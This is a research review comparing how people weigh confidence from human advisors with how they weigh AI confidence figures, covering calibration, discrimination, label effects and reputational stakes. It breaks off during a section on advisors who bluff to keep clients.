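# Differences between human advisor confidence and AI probability outputs

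## What human advice studies found, and what an AI confidence figure is

Advisor confidence is how sure an advisor claims to be. For example, a doctor may call a diagnosis almost certain, or a weather forecaster may put the chance of rain at 70%. For decades, psychologists have run experiments to test whether people are more likely to follow a more confident advisor, and how they react when that advisor turns out to be wrong.

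AI systems now attach similar-looking numbers to their answers. A program that reads X-rays may print "pneumonia, 87%", and a language model (a system that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, like the one behind ChatGPT) will supply a percentage if asked. Some of the findings about human advisors probably apply to these figures, but there are differences. A human advisor who is often sure and often wrong loses clients. That penalty doesn't apply to a language model, though its developer can rescale its figures after training. Readers may take the figure for a measured statistic, and it can change when the model or the wording of the question changes. Anyone deciding how far to rely on that 87% needs to know both what the human studies found and what the figure represents.

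### How the experiments measure advice-taking

Most of the evidence comes from judge-advisor studies, experiments in which a person (the judge) makes a judgment, receives advice and may then revise the judgment. The task is usually to estimate a number, such as the distance between two cities, and some studies pay for accuracy. From three numbers the researchers compute the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

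Suppose the judge guesses 400 km, the advisor says 500 km, and the judge settles on 430 km. The judge has moved 30 of the 100 km between the two estimates, so the weight on advice is 0.3. The weight would be 0 if the judge stayed at 400 km and 1 if the judge adopted the advisor's 500 km.

The usual benchmark for the weight of advice is 0.5, because the errors of two independent guesses partly cancel when averaged. If the true distance is 460 km, the judge guesses 400 km and the advisor guesses 500 km, their average is only 10 km off. People usually give advice less weight than this. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The experimenters' description of the advisor affected the weight most. Participants moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description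 suggested poor advice, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards apparently good ones. The effect of the advice's actual accuracy is harder to assess, because the team could code accuracy for only 35% of the results.

The 0.39 average is probably a little high. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights had gone unpublished, and researchers typically score a move away from the advice as zero, which raises the average. A bigger limitation for studying confidence is that only a few of the studies supplied data on how confident the advisor was. The pooled figure therefore measures how far people move towards advice in general, not the effect of an extra 20 points of expressed confidence.

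An average can also hide how individuals respond to advice. A mean of 0.3 could come from everybody moving 30% of the way, or from three people in ten adopting the advice fully and seven ignoring it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits this concern to the psychologists Soll and Larrick. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues examined it using more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies, classifying each response as declining, adopting or compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. The difference matters if the advice is bad, because having three users in ten fully accept a wrong answer poses a different risk from having all ten move partway toward it.

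### Confidence as a stand-in for knowledge

The confidence heuristic is the tendency to treat a more confident advisor as better informed when the listener has little else to go on. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a theoretical proposal by Thomas and McFadyen. Their argument is roughly that people with better evidence feel surer and generally sound surer, so a listener who wants the same outcome as the speaker does well to show deference, that is, to move towards the speaker's judgment because of what the speaker says. The argument depends on that shared interest, so a used-car dealer's confidence in a car is much weaker evidence for the buyer.

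Pulford and colleagues asked pairs of students to pick a suspect from nine photographs. On the main trials, one partner had a good likeness of the suspect and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's picture. Consistent with the heuristic, better evidence went with more confidence, and confidence persuaded. A later experiment, which used geometric shapes instead of faces, found similar effects over instant messaging and face to face. Confidence can therefore persuade without voice or body language, which is one reason to suspect that text from a machine could do the same.

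Confidence can also persuade people when it doesn't reflect greater accuracy. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisors who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One advisor's probabilities were reasonable given the results, and the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the extreme advisor. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), both advisors called the same number of stocks correctly out of 24, but two thirds of the students would still have preferred to hire the overconfident one. The students also thought that advisor was more knowledgeable. As far as the published summaries indicate, the students had no money at stake, so the result shows their impressions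 of the advisors more than how they would choose if a mistake could lose them money.

Two studies on witnesses point the other way. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, gave people testimony about a car accident. According to The Psychologist's account of the experiment, the confident witness seemed more credible until people learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. The unconfident witness then seemed more credible. The error damaged the confident witness's credibility more because that witness had vouched for the mistaken claim. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, concluded that people presume confidence is a valid cue only until they learn how well an informant's confidence matches their record, and then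 give that match more weight than confidence or accuracy alone.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that people catch out an overconfident witness but hire an overconfident stockpicker because the witness's error is easier to use. Spotting one glaring mistake takes no arithmetic, whereas comparing two columns of probabilities with 24 outcomes does. They therefore varied how easily people could learn whether the advisor was right.

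Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional advisor then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged either 95% or 30%. Some advisors were right five times in a row and others were wrong five times in a row. In the first study, 184 participants saw the true weight after each of those rounds. They gave the confident advisor who was repeatedly wrong a credibility rating of 2.23, compared with 2.84 for the hesitant advisor who was repeatedly wrong. How far participants moved towards the advice depended on the advisor's accuracy, and confidence had no reliable effect.

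The second study, with 377 participants, gave feedback on the advisor to one group for free, withheld it from another, and sold it to a third at one lottery ticket per photograph. (A perfect answer earned two tickets.) The average weights on advice came out like this:

| Feedback on the advisor | Confident advisor | Hesitant advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| One lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |

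The gap in the top row is small enough to be chance, but the other two are not. Without feedback, people moved almost all the way to the confident advisor's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They moved as far toward an accurate, confident advisor's answer as people who had seen the results, even though they rated that advisor much lower (3.54 against 4.41).

When feedback cost something, participants bought it only about 22% of the time, averaging 1.58 times out of five for a hesitant advisor and 0.63 for a confident one. An advisor's confidence made people less likely to buy the feedback that would have exposed it as unfounded. Someone who asks an AI system a question because they don't know the answer, and then moves on, is much like a participant in the bottom two rows.

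### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

Advisors do not always lose customers by hedging. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) covers 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who predicted sports results, US deaths from COVID-19 or other people's preferences. They then saw an advisor's best guess, either alone or with a confidence interval, which is a range and the chance that the truth lies inside it (for instance, a best guess of 45 points, with a 75% chance of between 30 and 60). In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with the interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of those. The effect was small, about 3 percentage points in the sports studies and 6 in the study of preferences.

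This contradicts the confidence heuristic less than it seems to. Gaertig and Simmons compared stated uncertainty with a bare best guess, which expressed no confidence at all, while Price and Stone compared strong claims with stronger ones. An interval may suggest that someone calculated the estimate. It also lets judges check their own guesses against it. In the preferences study, a 95% interval raised the share of choices that went to the advisor from 36% to 46% when the participant's own guess fell outside the interval. When the guess fell inside, the share did not rise and may have dropped slightly.

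In ten of the 12 studies, the advisor was a statistical model rather than a person, so part of the research described as being about human advice is already about machines. Most of the intervals came from past data, betting odds or published forecasting models, a basis that a chatbot's number may lack.

Not everyone uses the heuristic. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who score high on a test of reflective thinking tend to take very high confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless certainty seems reasonable in the situation. Advisors whose confidence varied from one prediction to the next also seemed more expert. This is a sensible cue, because an advisor who is equally sure of everything doesn't help the listener decide which claims to doubt.

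### Calibration and discrimination

The rest of this report relies on two properties of a confidence figure that ordinary speech doesn't clearly distinguish. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. If a system is well calibrated, claims it makes at 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The two invented systems below each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

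| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| B | 95% | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| B | 75% | 50 | 28 | 56% |

System A has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Its confidence figure matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help a user find the 30 wrong answers. System B is overconfident at both levels, by 11 and 19 points, but its 95% answers are correct more often than its 75% answers. A user with time to check only half the answers can therefore focus on the 75% ones.

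Standard scores measure both calibration and discrimination. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of answers, weighted by group size. It is 0 points for A and 15 for B. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. This is 0.50 for A, the same as a coin toss, and 0.67 for B. With enough past results, someone could also recalibrate B's figures by reading 95% as 84% and 75% as 56%. Recalibration can't help separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives every answer the same figure.

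The human studies don't all use "calibration" this way. Tenney and colleagues meant being confident when right and unconfident when wrong, which is closer to discrimination. Sah and colleagues used the same definition, so they counted a hesitant advisor as well calibrated despite 30% confidence and five wrong answers out of five. Strict calibration would require the advisor to be right about 30% of the time. The finding that "calibration overrides confidence" is therefore mostly about whether confidence rises and falls with correctness. It is weaker evidence that people notice when an advisor who says 90% should say 75%.

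Both properties describe a system's answers as a group, not any single answer. A perfectly calibrated system can still be wrong on an answer it gives with 90% confidence, and a user who has seen three answers from a system knows almost nothing about either property.

### Where an AI confidence figure comes from

In this report, a confidence figure is any number an AI system gives for how likely its answer is to be right. Systems produce these figures in three main ways.

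The oldest method is to read a probability off the system's output. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, typically gives each category a score, and the scores add up to 1. The 87% for pneumonia is such a score. Similarly, a language model assigns a token probability to each candidate for the next piece of text at every step. If the question is multiple choice and the model gives 0.62 to "A", 0.20 to "B", 0.10 to "C" and 0.08 to "D", the confidence figure for "A" is 62%. For an open question, the model first writes an answer, then a second prompt asks whether that answer is true. If "true" gets 0.45 and "false" gets 0.15, the figure is 0.45 divided by their total of 0.60, or 75%.

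Another way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. If 14 out of 20 answers agree, even if they are worded differently, the figure is 70%. This measures consistency, so a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it 20 times out of 20 and score 100%.

Most users will see AI confidence as a stated percentage, which the model writes out when asked. The "70%" in "I'm 70% sure" is generated text like the rest of the reply. It is not guaranteed to match the token probabilities behind the answer, or how often the model would give the same answer if asked again, so one model can produce three different confidence figures for the same question.

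In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) review research on how well people and language models judge their own answers. They report that confidence figures from token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated percentages do. A model can therefore contain information about its own reliability that its written reply leaves out. The figure shown to a user may be the less informative one, and a user who doesn't know which method produced it can't tell.

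### How alike are human and machine self-assessments?

Human and AI confidence are alike on the surface. Steyvers and Peters report that when people and language models do the same task, both tend to be overconfident, and both can tell their correct answers from their incorrect ones to a similar degree. Both use words like "likely" and "probably" for roughly similar probabilities, and training can improve the self-assessments of both. One theory of human certainty holds that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another, which is close to asking a model the same question 20 times and counting how often its answers agree.

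The review illustrates the pattern with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. On multiple-choice questions, its confidence figures were too high on average, but a right answer had a 78% chance of getting a higher figure than a wrong one. Larger models have tended to do better on both measures, so these values are a poor guide to current systems.

Researchers generally think that human confidence rests on a separate evaluation of the thinking that led to an answer. Steyvers and Peters argue that a language model may not make such an evaluation unless it is designed or prompted to. Models are also worse than people at distinguishing a speaker's belief from their own when interpreting an uncertain statement. They also seem to avoid expressing uncertainty, perhaps because training has fitted their style to people who prefer answers without it. Users who know little about a subject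 are especially at risk of being misled, since they are worse at judging expertise and may rely on surface features such as an answer's length.

So the similarity between AI and human confidence is in their averages on particular tasks. It gives some reason to expect an AI's stated percentage to be too high, as a person's often is, but much less reason to expect it to be wrong in the same cases as a person's.

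### Two questions to keep apart

Only experiments on people can show whether they respond to an AI's confidence as they do to a person's. Whether they should respond the same way depends on how often answers with a given confidence figure prove right, whether anyone has corrected the figure, and whether the advisor faces consequences for misplaced confidence. People might treat an AI's 90% as they treat a consultant's and be wrong to, because the system's 90% answers are right only 60% of the time. They might also wrongly disregard a figure with an excellent record.

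Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, measured how far people's use of advice departs from the best use of it. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, stated their confidence, saw an artificial adviser's judgment and confidence, and then made a final decision. Each participant met seven advisers based on their own performance. One was 20 points more accurate than the participant and another 20 points less accurate. Two had the same accuracy as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident and the other 20 points less. Another two differed in whether their confidence closely tracked their accuracy or was unrelated to it. The seventh matched the participant on all three traits. The researchers used a statistical model to calculate, for each trial, the best use of all the information available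 to the participant.

Participants adjusted to the different advisers, which generally helped, but they were still much less accurate than they could have been, especially with the better advisers. They gave too much weight to their own judgments and confidence, and they didn't consistently use what they had learned about an adviser overall when judging the next answer. The experimenters had kept motives and social framing out of the task, so those are unlikely to explain the errors. Lack of information doesn't explain them either, because the same errors persisted in the second experiment, where participants received an explicit description of each adviser and of their own performance.

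Publishing an AI system's track record may therefore not be enough. A user may know that the system's past answers given with 90% confidence were right only 70% of the time, and still take the next 90% at face value.

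## Checking whether people respond to AI confidence as they do to human confidence

The most direct way to compare responses to human and AI confidence is to show people the same behaviour twice and change only who they think produced it. Colombatto and Fleming (2026) did this in seven preregistered experiments, reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*. In most of the experiments, people assumed that a machine was surer of its choices than a person who behaved identically. Participants watched choices and guessed how sure the chooser was, but they never saw a confidence figure from either source. The results are therefore about how much confidence people attribute to an AI, not how they respond to a stated probability such as 87%.

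### Identical choices under two labels

In the first experiment, 113 participants watched "another person" and a "robot" pick which of two patches of visual noise hid a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the chooser seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers used one earlier participant's results to generate both sets of choices, so the robot and the person were about equally accurate and fast. Participants still gave the robot an average rating of 54.2, compared with 45.7 for the person.

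Participants gave higher confidence ratings to quick choices and to correct ones, much as people tend to be more confident in their own quick and correct answers. But they expected the robot's confidence to depend less on task difficulty than the person's. Someone who expects this of AI systems in general may be slow to suspect that a system is doing poorly on a hard question.

Later experiments changed the task and the description of the machine:

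| Experiment | What participants watched | AI's rating | Person's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding the striped pattern, with human-like timing | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | The same task, with faster and more regular choices | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3 | As in 2, but with a "computer algorithm" and no pictures of the choosers | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 | Choosing which of two countries has the larger or smaller population | 63.2 | 59.1 |
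| 6 | Naming the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The gap was smaller for general knowledge, and there was no overall difference for emotions. In the emotion task, participants gave the higher rating to whichever they watched second, the person (73.2 against 68.9 for the AI) or the AI (71.0 against 67.4 for the person). Colombatto and Fleming suggest that people thought better of the AI after seeing humans make odd choices. A simpler explanation may be that ratings rose as the task went on.

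Experiment 7 tested whether beliefs about accuracy could produce the gap. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and saw whether each choice was correct. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, and participants got no feedback. Participants rated the confidence of the algorithm with the better history at 58.9 and the other's at 55.1. So believing that a system is accurate makes it seem more confident, but a 25-point difference in past accuracy moved the ratings by less than 4 points, while the robot label in Experiment 1 moved them by more than 8. The researchers suspect that people also generally tend to see machines as confident.

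Only Experiment 5 was about taking advice. The 52 participants made their own choice, saw what a person or an algorithm had chosen, and could then switch. They disagreed with the advice on 36% of trials and switched on about 30% of those. The odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice came from the algorithm as when it came from a person (a log-odds coefficient of 1.37). For example, someone who would switch to a person's answer in 20% of disagreements would switch to the algorithm's in about 50%.

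That experiment can't show that perceived confidence caused the extra switching, because participants didn't rate the advisor's confidence. They may have thought that an algorithm would be better at spotting stripes. The researchers also registered their first five experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, and people's assumptions about AI have probably changed since then.

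### Earlier tests of human and AI labels

An older study, *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022), came closer to testing confidence figures. Participants answered on a slider that ran from "definitely" one option to "definitely" the other. They then saw advice as a position on the same slider, which showed how confident it was, and could change their answer. The advice was based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants. The researchers told one group that it came from a human and the other that it came from an AI, and told both that the source was 80% accurate.

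The label affected how often people changed their answers:

| Task | Changed after "human" advice | Changed after "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting to an art period | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Identifying the city in a photograph | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% |
| Guessing income from census data | 41.8% | 47.5% |

Participants expected an AI to beat the average person at every task except sarcasm, so they used advice more often when it came from the source they thought was better. When people changed their answers, the researchers found no reliable difference between the labels in how much they changed them.

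People also used advice more when it was more confident. When the advice's confidence rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the odds that a participant would change their answer rose by about 24%. The same increase in the participant's own confidence lowered those odds by about 44%. But the researchers' statistical model estimated the effect of confidence across the AI and human labels combined, so it can't show whether a very confident AI is more or less persuasive than an equally confident human. The team released its data, so somebody could check.

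In a follow-up, Vodrahalli and colleagues told another group that the source was 95% accurate, and the confidence of individual pieces of advice no longer reliably affected whether people used them. A strong claim about a system's overall accuracy may therefore make people pay less attention to its confidence in a particular answer. In a second follow-up, 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion, using advice from a real image classifier. They changed their answers about 30% of the time, whether the advice was labeled as human or AI. The researchers note that the "human" was an unknown source, whereas doctors usually get advice from colleagues they know and trust.

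In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 students exam answers from GPT-3.5, without confidence figures, and said they came from either an "AI chatbot" or an "expert". Zhang had predicted that students would give more weight to advice labeled as a chatbot's, but the label had no reliable effect. The advisor's record mattered much more. For every 10-point rise in the advice's apparent accuracy, students gave it about 6 points more weight under the chatbot label and 5 points more under the expert label, but the difference between labels wasn't reliable.

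A more recent experiment, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), found that giving a panel of AI advisors a human-like appearance did not significantly change how much people relied on it. The comparison had no human advisors, so it only shows that looking human isn't enough to change reliance.

These label effects may not last, because they seem to depend on what people think AI is good at. Someone who doubted in 2022 that a machine could detect sarcasm might not doubt it now.

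### How an AI's confidence affects the user's own

When people make decisions together, their confidence levels tend to converge. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether this also happens with an AI that displays its confidence as a percentage. They asked 270 participants to predict whether other people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 where they gave their own answer and saw the AI's prediction and confidence, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants working alone were right about 64% of the time.

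Participants' average confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's in the second stage, and was still closer to it in the third stage, after the AI had gone, than at the start. Some people who had begun more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI didn't simply raise everyone's confidence. The effect was similar whether the AI advised the participant, shared the decision or decided by itself while the participant watched. It was weaker when participants were told after each question whether they were right, and their confidence in the third stage was then no longer reliably closer to the AI's than in the first.

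For most participants this made calibration worse. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's 80% took them further from their own success rate. Suppose someone is right 64% of the time and reports 70% confidence, which is 6 points too high. If working with the AI raises their confidence to 76% without improving their accuracy, they are now 12 points too high.

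This can also make people less willing to take the AI's advice. Among participants who used the AI as an advisor, those with worse calibration more often stuck to a wrong answer when the AI had the right one. Li and colleagues think this is because people who feel surer of themselves listen less to advice. If so, even a well-calibrated AI confidence figure can lead users to reject good advice by making them more confident in their own judgment.

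The experiment had no human advisor. It also had no control group that completed the three stages without seeing the AI's figures, so practice may explain some of the change. Two people can each adjust their confidence towards the other's, but in this experiment only the user's confidence changed.

Two other studies support the idea that confidence spreads from the AI to the user. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale). In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) found that AI advice can raise people's confidence even without a certainty figure. They asked 300 people to plan events and randomly gave some of them AI advice. Those who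 got it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each plan the AI offered, and people who relied on the advice tended not to notice.

### Confidence that people infer from the wording

A chatbot's reply usually doesn't include a percentage for how confident the model is, so users have to judge from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in experiments with 301 participants, reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They used answers from three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with confidence figures that they had computed from the model's token probabilities and not shown to participants.

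People generally overestimated how often the models were right. They were also worse than the hidden figures at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, fairly sure or very sure. When the wording matched the hidden figure, people gave better-calibrated estimates and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

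How much people overestimated the models' accuracy depended partly on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. Anyone who expected a model to do as well as it does on everyday questions would have guessed too high. The pattern fits the confidence heuristic, because people who didn't know the answer relied on how sure the text sounded. But nobody read the same explanations under a human's name, so the study can't show whether sounding sure would have helped a human advisor as much.

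### When confidence doesn't persuade

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite of the confidence heuristic in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. Their 373 participants read people's accounts of events such as surgery or a car accident and judged whether each was truthful. An invented AI lie detector gave every account a score from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants answered on the same scale. The detector was right 54% of the time for one group and 89% for the other. The more confidently it called an account a lie, the further participants' answers were from its score.

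That distance is a misleading measure of rejection. Imagine someone who starts at zero and always moves halfway towards the AI. They end up 2.5 points away from a score of −5 and 22.5 points away from a score of −45, although the more confident accusation has persuaded them more. A better test is where participants' own answers ended up. Adding the average distances that Loconte and colleagues report to the middle of each confidence band gives these approximate averages for accounts the AI called lies:

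| AI's confidence that it was a lie | AI's score | Participants' score, 54% detector | Participants' score, 89% detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecisive | −5 | +1 | +3 |
| Poorly confident | −14.5 | +1 | −3 |
| Moderately confident | −24.5 | −3 | −10 |
| Confident | −34.5 | −7 | −9 |
| Very confident | −45 | −6 | −19 |

More confident accusations generally made people more suspicious, especially when they came from the accurate detector, but people's suspicion changed much less than the AI's score did. Some caution was reasonable with the detector that was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With the accurate detector, caution made participants' judgments less accurate than they could have been. Given a random true account and a random false one, participants' scores would rank them correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI's own scores.

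The researchers suggest that people overrate their ability to spot lies and don't like accusing someone who may be innocent. Either explanation could apply just as well when the accuser is a confident human, but the experiment didn't include one. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people distrust confidence because it comes from a machine.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that people can ignore a displayed confidence figure. In its trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. On one type of question, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents with confidence figures and explanations, and then gave its final answer. Across 1,440 of these decisions, the agents' confidence did not strongly predict whether a team switched its answer.

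One of the researchers also watched recordings of the games and noted the reasons teams gave when revising their answers. Agreement between the AI agents accounted for 54.8% of decisions and the players' own knowledge for 35.0%. Confidence figures accounted for only 2.2%, and the teams that followed them were right 52.3% of the time. In one case, an agent backed the team's answer with 95% confidence while another gave a different answer with 80%. The players chose the second agent's answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the question's text.

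The teams had good reason to ignore the confidence figures. Different people had built the agents, and when the players and agents disagreed, choosing an answer by its confidence figure worked little better than chance. Players could also discuss the question, compare two answers and learn about the agents over several rounds, whereas people use the confidence heuristic when they have little else to go on. However, the study was observational, so confident answers may have differed from hesitant ones in other ways, such as the quality of their explanations.

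### Which human findings carry over

People mostly respond to AI confidence in the same direction as they do to human confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people use confident advice more, and Li and colleagues found that an AI's confidence can affect how confident the user is. Confident-sounding text also persuades people who can't judge the answer for themselves. With both kinds of advisor, confidence has less effect when people have better evidence, such as feedback or a second opinion.

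The main difference is in what people assume before they see any confidence figure. On tasks that seem to suit machines, they assume an AI is more confident than a person who behaves identically, and they tend to use its advice more often. This advantage disappeared for judging emotions and reversed for sarcasm, so subtracting a fixed amount from every AI figure wouldn't correct for it.

It's still unclear whether the same stated percentage has the same effect when it comes from a human advisor as when it comes from an AI. Suppose that raising a human advisor's stated confidence from 60% to 90% increases the weight on advice from 0.3 to 0.5. The same change in an AI's figure might have a larger or smaller effect. Testing this requires an experiment that varies the percentage and whether the advice is labeled as human or AI independently, and checks whether the effect of one depends on the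 other. None of the direct comparisons reports that test. People may understand an AI's percentage differently from a person's, which would make the result harder to interpret.

There is even less evidence about what happens after a mistake. Nobody seems to have repeated Sah and colleagues' experiments on confident but wrong advisors with an AI alongside the human. The closest evidence is an anecdote from Gor and colleagues, in which an AI agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game. But the players in that setting heard the right answer straight away and could lose points for wrong answers.

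## Asking what the advisor loses by being wrong

The trivia players could penalize the agent for being wrongly 90% sure of "Willy Wonka" only by muting it. A human teammate who made that mistake would probably have felt foolish and been more careful about the next answer. One theory of communication holds that confident people are worth believing because they risk their reputation if they are wrong. If so, an AI's confidence seems to deserve less weight, because the AI has no reputation of its own to lose.

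Advisors risk losing future trust if a confident claim proves wrong, which discourages bluffing. But caring about their reputation also gives people a reason to bluff. The company behind an AI has something to lose even if the AI doesn't, though rarely much over a single answer.

### Why a confident speaker may be worth believing

Speakers can lie or exaggerate, so listeners need a reason to believe them. In *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) explain that a speaker can provide one by committing to a message, which means accepting a loss if the message proves unreliable. The speaker might have to pay for the damage or might lose listeners' trust. Sounding confident is a way of committing, because a more confident claim exposes the speaker to a bigger loss. Speakers therefore have reason to save their confidence for claims they can support,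 and listeners have reason to take confidence as a sign of that support. *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* likens the strength of a speaker's commitment to the size of a bet.

A made-up example shows how much a listener can learn from such a bet. Suppose a consultant gains 1 point of a client's trust by being confident and right, loses 4 points by being confident and wrong, and neither gains nor loses by hedging. If p is the consultant's chance of being right, sounding confident pays on average only when

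p × 1 > (1 − p) × 4

So p has to be above 80%. A client who knows the stakes can infer that a consultant who sounds sure thinks the claim is more than 80% likely. If the client discovers only one error in four, the average loss from an error falls from 4 points to 1, and the threshold drops to 50%. A consultant who cares only about trust and loses nothing by being wrong will always sound sure, so the client learns nothing from that confidence.

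Vullioud and colleagues tested the account in four experiments. In the first three, participants received the same advice from a confident sender and an unconfident one. They were more likely to follow the confident sender, but once they learned that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident sender more. The last two experiments compared this with a choice between senders who differed in competence. Participants followed the more competent sender, who then lost less trust over the bad advice than the confident sender did.

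This last result matters for AI, which people often follow mainly because they think it is good at the task and only partly because it sounds sure. If they judge AI as they judge people, they may lose less trust in it after a confident mistake than they would in a person they had believed for sounding sure.

### Which confident mistakes people punish

People mostly forgive a confident mistake if the speaker had good grounds for it. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, gave 217 people statements from two witnesses to a car accident. One was sure who the passenger was and the other wasn't. In the first experiment, participants learned that both witnesses had named the wrong man, and then that the real passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. In the second, they learned that both witnesses were right, and then that security footage showed neither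 could have seen the passenger's face. At each stage they rated the witnesses' credibility from 1 to 6:

| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unsure witness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: the statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| Both witnesses were wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| The passenger had a twin | 4.07 | 3.94 |
| Experiment 2: the statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Both witnesses were right | 4.79 | 4.10 |
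| Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 |

The twin restored most of the confident witness's credibility. The footage damaged the confident witness's credibility more than the unsure one's, even though both had been right. So people punish confidence that goes beyond the evidence, whether or not the claim turns out to be true. They can only do this if they know what the evidence was. Someone who sees "pneumonia, 87%" on a screen usually doesn't know, and so can't tell a reasonable figure that turned out wrong from a baseless one.

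How a person expresses confidence also affects the penalty for being wrong. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), 444 people chose a partner for a task that involved reading emotions from faces. Some read statements in which one candidate said he had done better than the vast majority in the practice round and the other said he had probably scored below average. Others watched videos without such statements, in which one candidate sprawled across the chairs and spoke firmly while the other hunched and mumbled. At first, 68% of the readers and 69% of the viewers picked the confident candidate. After everyone learned that both candidates had done badly, his share fell to 40% among the readers but was still 67% among the viewers.

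Tenney and colleagues think that people can deny confidence they expressed through body language, since nobody can show exactly what they were claiming by speaking firmly. To test this, they showed 536 people videos of candidates using a tablet. Some viewers believed the candidates were doing the emotion task, and others believed they were rating products. After the bad scores came out, 47% of the first group chose the confident candidate, compared with 63% of the second. Both groups saw the same behavior, but only the first could connect it to a claim that had turned out false.

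A chatbot's assured tone is deniable in much the same way. A stated percentage is also hard to penalize after a single mistake, even though it is explicit and belongs to one answer. One wrong answer shows that "I'm certain" was too confident, but even a well-calibrated system gets some of its 87% answers wrong. Proving that the figure was too high takes a long record of answers, which few people keep for a human advisor, let alone a chatbot.

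### Reputation also gives people a reason to bluff

A stake seems to keep advisors honest, but Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues (2017) found in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* that it can also make them less honest. In their game, two advisors competed for a client who was looking for a coin in a black or a white urn. Each round, the client picked an advisor to follow. The advisors then briefly saw a grid of black and white squares that showed how likely the coin was to be in each urn, and gave their advice on a scale from "certainly black" to "certainly white". Everyone saw both advisors' answers and the contents of the chosen urn. About 120 people played an advisor, while a computer played the client and the rival.

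On average, the advisers claimed more confidence than the grid justified. They exaggerated more when the client had picked the rival, and most of all when they had been outperforming the rival and the client still ignored them. The same pattern appeared when 48 people played all three roles. But about a third of the advisers in the main experiment tended to do the opposite, growing more confident when the client picked them.
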